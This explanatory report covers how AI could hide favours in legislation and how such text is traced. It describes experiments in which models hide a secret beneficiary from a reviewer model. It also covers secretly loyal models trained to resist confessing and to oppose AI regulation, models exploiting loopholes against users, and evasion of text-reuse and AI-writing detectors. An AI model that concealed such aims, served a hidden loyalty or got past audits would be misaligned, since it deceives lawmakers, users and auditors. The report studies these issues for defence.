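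The researchers started with 125,246 bills introduced in Congress since 2003 and kept those with summaries of up to about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). They took 121 companies from Nay's data and used software to score how closely each company's business matched each bill. A company became a candidate for a bill if its score was within 3 percent of the best match's, and they dropped bills with fewer than four candidates. This left 936 bills, each with roughly 4 to 12 candidates, and 4,439 bill-company pairs. They ran the experiment once for each pair, with that company as the secret client.

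In each run, the lobbyist wrote three amendments and a private note on how each would help the client. It was instructed to keep the company's name and identifying details out of the amendments and to make them sound good for the public. The critic then compared every pair of candidate companies, naming the one in each pair that would gain more from the amendments. This takes six comparisons for four candidates and 66 for twelve. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard statistical method, turned the results into a ranking by giving each company a strength w, such that company i beats company j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j). The critic was counted as having identified the client if the client had the highest strength.

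When the critic identified the client correctly, it explained what had revealed the client. The lobbyist used the explanation to plan and write a second draft, and a third if the critic identified the client again. The run ended as soon as the critic ranked another company first. A model also checked each draft against the lobbyist's private notes to see whether the amendments would still produce the planned benefits.

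The largest model was Qwen 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It played both lobbyist and critic, with the following results.

| Qwen 72B as lobbyist and critic | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the critic had ranked the client first every time | 83.7% | 59.9% | 41.3% |
| The same, counting first or second place as a success | 92.1% | 78.6% | 64.0% |
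| Planned benefits kept, all runs | 96.1% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Planned benefits kept, where the critic missed the client | 91.0% | 84.8% | 76.3% |

After two revisions, the critic identified the company meant to benefit 42.4 percentage points less often, while the share of benefits kept fell by only 12.6 points. Together, these figures imply that slightly under half of the planned benefits were in amendments that the critic attributed to another company.

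Telling the model to hide the benefit also made the client harder to identify. In a test with Qwen 14B on a tenth of the data, the critic identified the client in 62.1 percent of first drafts under the standard instructions, and in 78.1 percent when the researchers left out the instruction to hide the benefit.

### How much of the fall came from better wording

Some of the 42.4-point fall would have happened even if the lobbyist had learned nothing. A run ended at the critic's first miss, so the client counted as identified at the end only if the critic was right three times in a row. If the lobbyist had written three independent drafts, a critic that is right 83.7 percent of the time would have identified the client in all three in about 59 percent of runs (0.837 cubed). The actual figure was 41 percent. On this calculation, repeated tries explain about 25 points of the fall and better wording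 explains about 17.

The 17 points are probably an underestimate, because the calculation assumes that all clients are equally hard to spot, when some are obvious however often the lobbyist rewrites the amendments. In the extreme case, if the critic always found 83.7 percent of the clients and never found the rest, repetition would cause no fall. The largest model's revisions therefore made its clients harder to identify.

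The same check is much less kind to the smaller models, each of which also played both roles.

| Model | First draft identified | Still identified after two revisions | Expected from three independent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 23.1% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 44.9% | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 61.1% | 35.8% | 22.8% |
| Yi 34B | 55.6% | 40.1% | 17.2% |
| Mixtral 47B | 45.4% | 20.5% | 9.4% |
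| Qwen 72B | 83.7% | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Only Qwen 72B ended with an identification rate below what independent drafts would produce. For the other five models, repetition alone could account for the entire fall, though revision may still have helped, since a mixture of easy and hard clients would mask its effect. In a test with Mixtral that counted first or second place as a success, identification fell from 66.2 to 40.6 percent over three drafts. It fell only to 47.7 percent when the researchers removed the step in which the lobbyist analyses its failure. That step seems to help, but nearly three-quarters of the fall happened without it.

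The distinction matters less if the drafter can consult the reviewer. A lobbyist with private access to the same reviewing model can keep generating drafts until one passes, and a draft that passes by luck works as well as one with better wording. The 41 percent figure applies to that lobbyist, and more tries would lower it. A lobbyist who gets a single attempt needs better wording. Among the clients that Qwen 72B had already identified once, it identified 72 percent again after the first revision, and 69 percent of those after the second. These rates are well below 84 percent, but a reviewer that still named the right company more than two times in three would be useful.

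The final rates should be compared with the chance of guessing correctly three times in a row, which is at most 1.6 percent with at least four candidates. A single random guess would be right far more often. Each candidate takes a turn as the client, so a critic that picked at random would be right once per bill on average, or 936 times in 4,439 (21 percent). Mixtral's final rate of 20.5 percent is close to the rate for a single guess but well above the rate for three, so even the weaker critics were getting information from the amendments.

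### Why a real bill is different

The lobbyist only had to write policy suggestions, which a lawyer would still have to turn into statutory text. For example, one of its amendments to a child nutrition bill, written to benefit a food retailer with many local suppliers, began "Include provisions to encourage the procurement of locally sourced and regional agricultural products". The critic read only the bill's title and summary, so the experiment didn't test whether the lobbyist could redefine "hospital" 300 pages away or hide a condition in a cross-reference, or whether the critic could find it. Real legislation offers more places to hide a benefit than the experiment did. But legal text also has to specify who qualifies, and a precise condition such as 480 to 500 kilowatts can let anyone with a list of manufacturers identify the beneficiary.

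The lobbyist often hid its client by making the amendment less specific. In one example, the client is a company developing treatments for heart disease, and the bill concerns stem cell research. The first draft told the National Institutes of Health to prioritise stem cell research on cardiovascular disease, and the critic identified the company. The draft that escaped detection instead called for support of regenerative medicine for "a wide range of diseases and conditions", which could still benefit the company but could also benefit many of its competitors.

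This is a serious problem for the headline result, because the scoring measured whether the client would still gain, not whether it would gain more than its rivals. If a revised amendment helps all the candidates equally, the critic can only guess which of them hired the lobbyist, and a wrong guess counts as a successful deception. A lobbyist might be satisfied with this, since a subsidy is worth having even when competitors receive it too. But a lawmaker who voted for the broader amendment would have been less misled than one who voted for the kilowatt range. Some of the fall in identification must be due to favours becoming weaker or less exclusive, and the published figures do not show how much.

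Some of the planned benefits were also far-fetched. For a bill on the Yurok Reservation, the lobbyist proposed sustainable infrastructure on behalf of a real estate investment trust, on the grounds that it would improve communication networks and so help the trust trade mortgage-backed securities faster. The automated check rightly gave that amendment a low score.

In other ways, the experiment made the critic's job unrealistically easy. The critic knew that a lobbyist had written the amendments and that one company on a short list was behind them. A reviewer of a real bill has no such list, and usually no reason to suspect a particular clause. The critic also had each company's business description. When the researchers left only the names, Qwen 14B's identification rate fell from 62.1 to 49.5 percent. But the short list also made the task harder in one way, because all the companies on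 it matched the bill closely and the critic had to choose one even when several would have gained. A human reviewer could instead report that the clause helps regenerative medicine companies, which would be enough for a lawmaker to start asking questions.

Every set of amendments had a secret client, so the experiment could not measure how often amendments without one would be wrongly flagged. Tests that plant flaws in only some texts can measure this false alarm rate.

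The models are also old. Apart from GPT-4-Turbo, which served as a critic in some runs, they were open-weight models far weaker than those legislative staff can use in 2026. Newer models would surely write subtler amendments, but they would also read them more carefully, and the results give only a hint of which improvement matters more. Larger lobbyist models hid the client better from the same critic. After two revisions, Qwen 72B still identified the client in 70.9 percent of runs with a 7B lobbyist, 48.0 percent with a 14B lobbyist and 41.3 percent with a 72B lobbyist. But a legislature can also upgrade its critic, and the experiment never tested a weak lobbyist from one generation against a strong critic from the next.

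### Nobody has tested whether it fools people

The paper's ten human evaluators had a different task. They looked at 100 runs of Qwen 72B and judged whether the amendments would produce the intended benefits. Their scores were close to the automated ones, at 90.4 percent against 91.0 for first drafts and 81.4 against 84.8 for second drafts. They considered 82.6 percent of the planned benefits substantial. They agreed with one another about three-quarters of the time, which is reasonable for questions like these but leaves many judgments about individual amendments open to dispute.

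None of the evaluators tried to find the secret client. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that they measured models deceiving other models, and that future work must study whether people would fall for the same amendments. The experiment therefore supports a claim about AI reviewers but doesn't show that AI can deceive lawmakers at any particular rate, although readers could easily take the title that way.

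The preprint's one link to actual legislatures is weak. Several of the states whose bills showed the biggest falls in identification, including North Dakota and New Mexico, rank low on the Squire Index, which measures how professional a state's legislature is, according to the preprint. But all the bills came from Congress and every reader was a language model, so the professionalism of a state's legislature could not have affected the result.

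People might do better or worse than the critic. An aide skimming 338 amendments would examine each one far less closely than a model that makes dozens of comparisons, but the aide can also call someone in the industry or remember who came to the office last week. A useful study would give legislative staff a mix of amendments with and without secret clients, under realistic time pressure, and ask which ones they would question. No such study appears to exist, nor does a replication of the experiment with current models.

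Work outside legislation suggests that models still have the necessary skill. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models ambiguous instructions that conflicted with the models' other goals. Stronger models noticed the ambiguity and used it to avoid doing what the user evidently wanted. Hiding an effect in a definition depends largely on the same ability to notice that a phrase has two readings and that one of them is convenient. The models that exploited loopholes also reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict, so a saved record of a model's reasoning could be good evidence of a clause's purpose.

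### When the aim belongs to the vendor

In the experiments by Nay and by Dogra's group, the model was instructed to help a client, as a hired lawyer might be, and the hidden aim was the client's. This kind of concealment is the most likely in practice because anyone with a chatbot and an interest in a bill can try it. The person who gave the instructions knows about them, so investigators have someone to question and perhaps a chat log to read.

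A vendor's aim is harder to trace, because the aide who asks for the draft may not know about it either. Suppose an aide asks for a neutral grant programme for hospital generators, and the company that sells the drafting tool has an arrangement with a manufacturer. The vendor could add a kilowatt requirement that favours the manufacturer to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. Users normally can't see these instructions, so the aide would submit the clause in good faith.

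Models generally follow such instructions when giving shopping advice. FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026) summarises tests in which models had to choose between a company's advertising income and the user's interests. Most favoured the company in various scenarios, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83 percent of the time. Users may be able to counter this easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier sponsorship experiments on twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect on all of them, except where the sponsored product was harmful. An aide could similarly ask a drafting tool for several versions of a clause and a table of who would qualify under each. But unlike a shopper, who already knows that other products exist, an aide may not realise that using a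 generator's rated output was a choice.

A vendor could also influence drafts without any instruction, if its model favours the company that made it. Researchers have looked for this favouritism since 2025 and have found modest and uneven effects. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how favourably models respond to news stories about their own makers and about other companies. It puts xAI's models at 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models to rank AI companies' products for various tasks. Models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark performance would justify, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest effect.

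Other tests did not consistently find that models favour their own company. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test of two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, in which neither rated code from its own company more favourably. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models saw a post that tagged one of several AI companies, then estimated how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percent higher when the tag was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no such increase for OpenAI, and Gemini gave a slightly lower probability for Google.

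None of these tests involved drafting, and it is unclear what a ranking error of 0.2 places would mean for a bill, if anything. But a small slant could matter more in legislation than in shopping, because many offices use the same few AI products. If one model consistently suggested a slightly narrower definition of "developer" in AI bills, that definition could turn up in a dozen legislatures and look like the standard wording as a result. AI regulation is the obvious area to check, because the companies that make the models also lobby on it. A researcher could ask models from several companies to draft the same AI liability bill and compare the exemptions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

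The slant may also be easier to change than the term "self-preference" suggests. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred whatever they associated with themselves, even when evaluating job candidates and proposals for security software. When the researchers got one model to identify as another, its preference shifted to the false identity. If a small vendor builds a drafting tool on another company's model, and the system prompt names the vendor as the model's maker, the tool might therefore favour that vendor.

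### Hidden loyalties and how often audits find them

A company, or an employee with access to training, could go further and deliberately train a model to serve someone's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to the operators, auditors or users. The definition excludes a published policy of favouring somebody, which customers can read and object to, and a model that goes wrong in ways nobody planned.

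In the best-known incident in a product on the market, users found in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it, according to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*. The company may well be right, and users noticed the behaviour within days of the release. But an aide who asked Grok for a clause on a subject Musk cares about would have had no reason to expect Musk's opinions to affect it.

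Researchers have since deliberately built models with hidden aims to test whether auditors can find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection, with 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these behaviours is opposition to AI regulation, in which the model subtly argues against safety oversight when discussing AI policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, and those trained with the more effective of two methods admitted the behaviour in no more than about 2 percent of answers to direct questions. Asking a drafting tool whether it has a hidden agenda is therefore unlikely to reveal one.

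An automated investigator then questioned each model and listed up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When it used ordinary conversation, the list included the right answer about 37 percent of the time. The best tools raised this above 50 percent by generating a wide variety of test prompts. These rates are generous because the investigator needed only one correct guess and knew there was something to find.

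Opposition to AI regulation was among the harder behaviours to detect in some of the models. In one group of models, the investigator never found it through conversation alone, but found it 88 percent of the time with a tool that interprets the model's internal activity. A legislature that rents a chatbot through a website can't use such a tool, because the tool requires access to the model itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports newer methods that do substantially better on some of the same 56 models, though one of these methods hardly improves on the baseline for models that learned their behaviour from example conversations.

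Narrow loyalties are especially hard to find because the model behaves normally until a particular subject comes up. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors did better when they knew whom the model was meant to serve, but still usually missed the loyalty. The improvement is slightly encouraging for legislatures, which can often guess whose interests to test for. For example, a state that buys a drafting tool from a company with a stake in data centre permits can start by testing it on bills about those permits.

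Researchers put the hidden behaviours in the audited models, so the results are not evidence that commercial models contain hidden loyalties. Training a loyalty into a widely used product would be a strange way to win one clause, because it risks exposure and a lobbyist can easily submit an amendment instead. It makes more sense for an actor who already has access to the model and wants a small advantage in many laws over many years.

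### When nobody chose the aim

A model could also shape a clause according to preferences no one deliberately gave it, such as a political slant. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which all of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain Danish parties when users asked whom to vote for. A model with such a tendency could also favour certain policy designs, such as a tax credit over a direct grant, and use them whenever an aide's request didn't specify a design.

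In 2023, Nay worried that AI could push law away from what citizens want, even without strong goals of its own, through a slow drift in many small decisions that people had stopped checking. He argued that AI should stop short of making law, but admitted that it is hard to say where help with drafting ends and lawmaking begins. He was describing letters to congressional offices. By 2026, aides were using models to write amendments, so where to draw that line had become a practical question.

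A clause that favors one side because of a model's habits is closer to a drafting error than to a hidden provision. Ordinary errors favor different sides, so some of them cancel out, but a model's habits would produce similar errors in every office that uses it. These errors should be easier to correct once someone notices them, because nobody would have an incentive to cover them up. Noticing them requires comparing many bills, though, and a reviewer normally sees one at a time.

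A model might also hide a provision that serves a goal of its own. The work on loopholes by Choi and colleagues shows that models can exploit ambiguous language when their goals conflict with a user's. But the researchers set up that conflict, and a model drafting a bill on generator grants has no evident stake in the outcome. The worry is again least far-fetched for AI regulation, because a bill might restrict how companies train or shut down the model helping to write it.

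There is no publicly documented case of a vendor or a model hiding an effect in legislation. There is also no documented case of a lobbyist using a model to do this, although that would be far easier and the clause would look like any other.

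## Tracing who wrote a bill's text

A clause that a lobbyist wrote looks like any other to someone who reads one bill at a time. Comparing the bill with thousands of others by computer can expose the clause, because groups that want the same law in several places tend to reuse their wording. Researchers and journalists have traced thousands of state bills to interest groups this way. But their methods work best when copying is easier than rewriting, and a language model can now rewrite a bill in seconds.

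### How a computer finds a copied passage

DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* describes a tool that fellows at Data Science for Social Good, a University of Chicago programme, built in 2015. The tool searches more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model bills for passages that match a given bill's text.

Running the careful part of this comparison on every pair of documents could have taken thousands of years, so a search engine first picks the 100 documents most similar to the bill. It gives the most weight to terms that are common in the bill but rare elsewhere.

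The tool then compares the bill with each of the 100, using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences. Two matching words add 2 points. A mismatch costs 1 point, and so does a gap, where one text has a word that the other lacks. The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each word of one document and a column for each word of the other. Each cell M(i, j) holds the best score of any passage that ends at word i of the first document and word j of the second:

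M(i, j) = the largest of M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 1, M(i, j−1) − 1, and 0

Here s is 2 if the two words match and −1 if they don't. The 0 resets the score when it would turn negative, so a new match can start further on and unrelated text around a copied paragraph doesn't lower that paragraph's score. The highest number in the table marks the end of the best match, and the algorithm works backwards from there to find the beginning.

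*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two bills that add a "compact for a balanced budget" to state law. The Alaska bill has the phrase "is amended by adding new sections to read", followed by "article 6" and the name of the compact. The North Carolina bill has "a new article" instead of "new sections", and its article is number 80. The thirteen matching words earn 26 points, and the two mismatched words and the gap for the extra "a" subtract 3, so the passage scores 23. DSSG found decent matches only above about 100. The passage is too short to prove much, and eight of the thirteen matching words are standard drafting language that could appear in any bill.

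Simpler plagiarism checkers treat a document as a "bag of words", counting the words and ignoring their order. DSSG points out that such a checker would struggle to find one page by a lobbyist in a 900-page bill because it compares whole documents, whereas alignment would find the page. But alignment only runs on documents the search engine has already picked. If the lobbyist's page is about hospital generators and the other 899 are about farming and defence, the page's source may not be among the 100 most similar documents. It is therefore better to split an omnibus bill into sections and search for each one separately.

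### Six words in a row

USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic used a cruder test in a two-year investigation with the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from news coverage, interviews and interest groups' websites, and used software to compare them with nearly 1 million bills introduced between 2010 and October 2018.

The software compared a bill with a model bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion". It then reduced each word to its root, so that "walked" and "walking" counted as the same, and looked for a run of at least six words that appeared in both. It gave pairs with such a run a score out of 100, based on the longest shared run and on how many runs of at least five and at least ten words they shared. The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

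Suppose a lobbyist copies a passage from a model bill and replaces a share p of the words, without adding or removing any. The alignment then gains, on average, 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points per word. The table shows the results when the replacements are evenly spaced.

| Words replaced | Longest shared run | Six-word test | Alignment points gained | Length needed to score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
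| None | Whole passage | Match | 12 per six words | 50 words |
| Every sixth word | 5 words | No match | 9 per six words | About 65 words |
| Every third word | 2 words | No match | 6 per six words | About 100 words |
| Every second word | 1 word | No match | 3 per six words | About 200 words |
| Two words in three | 1 word | No match | None | Never |

Replacing every sixth word completely defeats the six-word test but has little effect on alignment, which needs only about 15 more words to reach a score of 100. Alignment fails once two out of three words are different.

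The even spacing matters a lot. If the lobbyist replaced one word in six at random, any given run of six words would have a 33 percent chance of surviving intact (5/6 to the sixth power), and a 65-word passage would almost certainly contain at least one intact run. Casual editing therefore wouldn't defeat the test, although the bill might still score below 80. Someone who knew the rule could easily defeat the test, for example by telling a language model to change at least one word in every six.

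A newspaper has to defend each accusation, so a test that misses some copies can be the right one for it. Joe Walsh, who worked on the Legislative Influence Detector, praised the newspapers' scores as easy to show and explain. A legislature's own reviewers could accept more false alarms, since they can ask the sponsor about a match before anyone publishes it.

They would need a way to handle the volume, though. Linder and colleagues ran alignment on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, comparing each with the 500 bills most similar to it. This produced about 225 million alignments, 1.3 million of which scored above 100. Many alignments consist of boilerplate, the standard language that bills share whatever their subject. To discount boilerplate, the researchers compared each alignment's vocabulary with that of 1,000 random alignments and lowered its score more the closer the match.

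### How many bills are copies

The newspapers published their results in 2019. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, more than 2,100 of which became law, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*. (The reporters' collection happened to contain a similar number of model bills.) The journalists estimated that another 10,000 bills below their cut-off were probably copies. A parallel analysis by the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of copied bills. The total depends heavily on how much shared text counts as copying.

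An academic study reached a similar number using a different method. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one leading business lobbying group with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. It used a classifier trained to recognise bills that shared either a proposal's specific language or its underlying concepts. The paper estimates that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from the group's proposals.

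The two counts do not confirm each other. The newspapers looked for near-copies of model bills from many groups, liberal and conservative, while the academics also counted borrowed concepts, from a single group and over a longer period.

The group's proposals accounted for about 0.8 percent of all bills introduced and 0.7 percent of those enacted, so bills based on them passed about as often as other bills. These bills were more common in legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions. That fits the usual explanation for copying, that legislators without staff take finished text from whoever offers it. Chatbots now give such legislators another source of finished text, which might reduce their dependence on lobbyists. Lobbyists could also run their own wording through a chatbot first, which would make it harder to recognise.

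All these counts miss model bills that the researchers didn't have. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, 2016) partly addresses this with a system called LobbyBack, which finds clusters of bills that share text and reconstructs the model they probably came from. The researchers applied it to more than 550,000 bills. But a cluster needs several bills, so the method can't trace a clause that a lobbyist wrote for a single bill.

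### Tracing the sections of one law

Text reuse can also show where the parts of an omnibus bill came from. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) applies this method to the Affordable Care Act. The act reached its final form when the Senate replaced the text of a six-page bill on mortgage subsidies for service members, and that bill's official history contains almost nothing about where the 906 pages of health law came from.

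The researchers split every version of every bill from the 2009–10 Congress into 119,704 sections, which made 7.2 billion possible pairs. They kept the 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences and aligned those character by character. They chose a cut-off after three people read a sample of 3,400 alignments and judged whether both texts proposed the same policy. Once software had removed most of the boilerplate, the cut-off caught 97 percent of the shared policies, and 65 percent of the alignments it selected did propose the same policy. Most of the errors were boilerplate the software had missed, so the researchers improved that filter before running the full analysis.

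Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. One matching section required large employers to give nursing mothers break time and a private place to express milk. Its earliest versions were two identical bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney, who later wrote proudly about the provision on her website. About a quarter of the matching bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican opposed the Act.

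Reviewers looking for hidden provisions may learn more from the 120 sections that matched nothing. Opponents have had less time to read and object to a section that first appears in the final text than one that sat in a public bill for months, so it makes sense to read the new sections first. Most will be harmless, since any large law needs some new text.

The method is weakest on text that is hard to understand, which is also where a hidden provision would be easiest to place. The three readers accepted only policies they could understand, and Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that this left out some obscure changes. Their example is an instruction to strike a few words, and everything after them, from a paragraph of the Foreign Service Act of 1980.

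A close match can also hide an important difference. Some tariff bills differ only in a couple of characters that describe the thickness of a textile fibre, and an algorithm that tolerates small edits will treat them as the same bill. Changing "shall" to "may" turns a duty into an option, but lowers the detector's score by 3 points (2 for the lost match and 1 as a penalty for the mismatch). A reviewer who finds that a section matches a well-known bill should therefore read the words that don't match.

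### What a match tells a reviewer

Linder and colleagues tested whether bills that share text propose similar policies. They took 34 tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped bills by subject, found 1,000 of the bills in their own data and made about 490,000 pairs from different states. Only 6 percent of the pairs came from the same table. Pairs with a text alignment score above 100 usually came from the same table, but the great majority of same-table pairs scored lower. On a measure that combines the share of high-scoring pairs that came from the same table with the share of same-table pairs that scored high, alignment got 0.17 out of 1, compared with 0.15 for a simple comparison of vocabulary and 0.06 for guessing.

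Their other two tests also supported the measure. Bills shared more text when they came from states that earlier research had identified as following each other's policies, and the highest-scoring pairs of bills tended to have sponsors with similar politics. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose a similar policy. But legislators in two states can propose the same policy in different words, so a low score is little evidence either way.

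In *Which bills are lobbied?*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) trained models on about 103,000 bills in Congress to predict from a bill's wording, without a source document for comparison, whether anyone had reported lobbying on it. The best models were right 78 percent of the time, or 88 percent when distinguishing heavily lobbied bills from bills with no lobbying.

This is less useful for finding hidden authors than it sounds. Health bills attract a lot of lobbying and commemorations attract very little, so a model can do fairly well by recognising the subject. By the paper's breakdown, someone who knew only each bill's subject heading could be right about 63 percent of the time. The model's other 15 percentage points of accuracy may reflect wording that lobbyists influenced, or finer differences in subject. In either case, the prediction can show only that someone probably lobbied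 on the bill, possibly against it, and not who wrote any of it.

### What AI rewording does to the evidence

DSSG admitted in 2015 that its detector misses bills rewritten to avoid detection. It argued that the tool would still make secrecy harder, because lobbyists would have to rewrite their text every time they wanted to introduce it. That argument was reasonable when a lawyer needed several days to rewrite a 20-page bill, but it is weak now that a chatbot can produce a different version for each of the 50 states.

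The best measurements of how much paraphrasing hinders text matching come from tests on scientific papers. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) describes a competition in which language models paraphrased paragraphs from one paper and inserted them into another, and the contestants' software had to find them. An older method that looks for shared word sequences found 8 percent of the reused text.

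Matching by meaning did far better. This method uses a language model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words. The best embedding model found 82 percent of the reused text, but 42 percent of what it flagged was wrong. Almost all the methods did worse when the paraphrasing model was instructed to reword more heavily.

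The 82 percent figure probably overstates how well the embedding model finds reused text. The organisers wrote in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that the 2025 test had lacked realism and that simple embedding comparisons could find the replaced paragraphs fairly easily. The same model found only 45 percent of the reused text in an older collection, where the copied passages were often shorter than a paragraph.

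The 2026 competition was closer to what a reviewer of legislation faces. Language models merged two to four papers into a new one, and contestants had to find the sources among 100,000 papers (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*). The winning system put 85 percent of the true sources in its top ten results and 96 percent in its top hundred. It searched for each sentence separately and combined ordinary word search with embeddings. Single sentences worked better than longer passages, which is another reason to search for the parts of a bill separately.

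These results also somewhat overstate how easily sources can be found, because the organisers selected test papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources, and a careful plagiarist would try to remove them. But it is encouraging that one team got 63 percent of the sources into its top ten using only word search on separate paragraphs. Paraphrasing breaks up long runs of words but leaves many of the unusual words in place.

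More of them should survive in legislation than in scientific prose, because a drafter can't freely replace words that have a legal effect. An exemption from section 716, for example, has to mention section 716. Numbers are especially likely to survive. The organisers of the 2026 competition noticed that language models treat numbers as hard facts and rarely change them when paraphrasing. If a lobbyist has a chatbot reword the generator clause, the range of 480 to 500 kilowatts will probably stay the same, since changing it would defeat the clause's purpose. A reviewer can search for a bill's unusual numbers in other bills, trade association papers and product brochures with little effort and no special software.

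### Matching bills by meaning

The evidence from actual bills predates the current models and concerns rewording by people. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) had nine people sort 4,721 pairs of subsections from the 2009–10 Congress into five classes, from identical to unrelated. They then compared Smith-Waterman with small language models trained on some of these judgments. They scored each method by F1, which is high only when a method finds most members of a class and rarely puts other pairs in it.

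Smith-Waterman alignment scored 37.7 out of 100, and the best language models scored about 77. Extra training on artificially altered subsections raised one of them to 79.9. The gap was much smaller on whole sections from the Affordable Care Act study, where the language model scored 45.3 and alignment scored 39.8.

Two details make the results less reassuring for finding hidden provisions. The models did worst, with an F1 of 51.9, on pairs that shared only one or two of several policy ideas, and a lobbyist's sentence inside a subsection of new text would produce such a pair. The researchers also dropped subsections of 30 words or fewer because their similarity is hard to judge, but a subsection that short can still set a kilowatt range. Today's language models are far larger and would surely do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with bills that an AI rewrote to hide their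 source.

A compromise is to keep alignment but reduce the penalties for mismatched words. Furnas's *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment* describes a method in which a mismatch between two related words can add to the score. With the detector's 2 points for a match, two words with a similarity of 0.8 out of 1 would earn 0.6 points instead of losing 1. If a lobbyist replaced two words in every three with synonyms that close, each group of three would add 3.2 points, compared with 0 under ordinary alignment. The method also shows the reader which words correspond, which a single embedding score does not.

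Furnas tested it on tweets by members of Congress and their challengers, and warned that exact matching may suit legislation better because "shall" and "may" are similar words with different legal effects. Every method that matches by meaning is poor at detecting when rewording has changed the law, even though it is good at finding the reworded source, so someone still has to compare the two texts closely.

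### Software that detects AI writing

Another approach is to ignore the source and look for signs that a language model wrote the text. Decker's estimates for the US Congress came from a commercial detector of this kind, which doesn't explain its decisions. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built a detector that does explain its decisions and used it on written statements from the UK Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish parliament.

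They took 1,400 older texts in each language, dating from 2014 to the end of 2020 for the UK and from 2014 to mid-2021 for Sweden. They had a language model summarise each text and had a model write a new text from the summary. The detector learned a weight for each word and pair of words, positive if it was more common in the AI versions and negative if it was more common in the originals. For example, "United Kingdom" has a positive weight and "UK" has a negative one. The detector adds up the weights in a text and flags the text if the total is zero or more.

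| Share of texts flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK statements, judged as a whole | 0.13% (2021) | 2.1% (January–April 2026) |
| UK statements with at least one flagged paragraph | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (January–April 2026) |
| Swedish motions, judged as a whole | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Swedish motions with at least one flagged paragraph | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

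The figures from before ChatGPT are effectively false alarm rates, since hardly anyone in a parliament could have been using a language model then. The rate for UK paragraphs was already 3.5 percent in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month, so chance or changing vocabulary can move it by a point or so. Neither could plausibly explain a rise to 15.5 percent. The researchers also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot" and found none that disclosed the use of AI. International guidelines recommend such disclosure but don't require it.

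The detector was fairly hard to fool by hand. One AI-written sentence had a total of 13.6, which fell to 8.8 when the researchers changed "United Kingdom" to "UK" and to 2.9 when they replaced several more words. An online tool advertised as making AI text sound human hardly changed the total. When they asked Gemini to make the text more human-like, its versions scored about −0.3 and just escaped detection, though they were much shorter. This was a single example, but it suggests that asking a chatbot to rewrite the text may work better than editing it by hand.

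A detector is likely to make more errors on bills than on statements and motions, which are ordinary political prose. Detectors rely on the author's choice of words, and legal drafting leaves little choice. To change a date, a lawyer and a language model will both write that a paragraph "is amended by striking" one date and inserting another. A detector could therefore flag the lawyer's text as AI-written or pass the model's text as human. Bills also contain many short provisions, and detectors make more mistakes on short texts. If legislative counsel have revised an AI draft, the text has mixed authorship, which Suvanto and colleagues did not try to measure.

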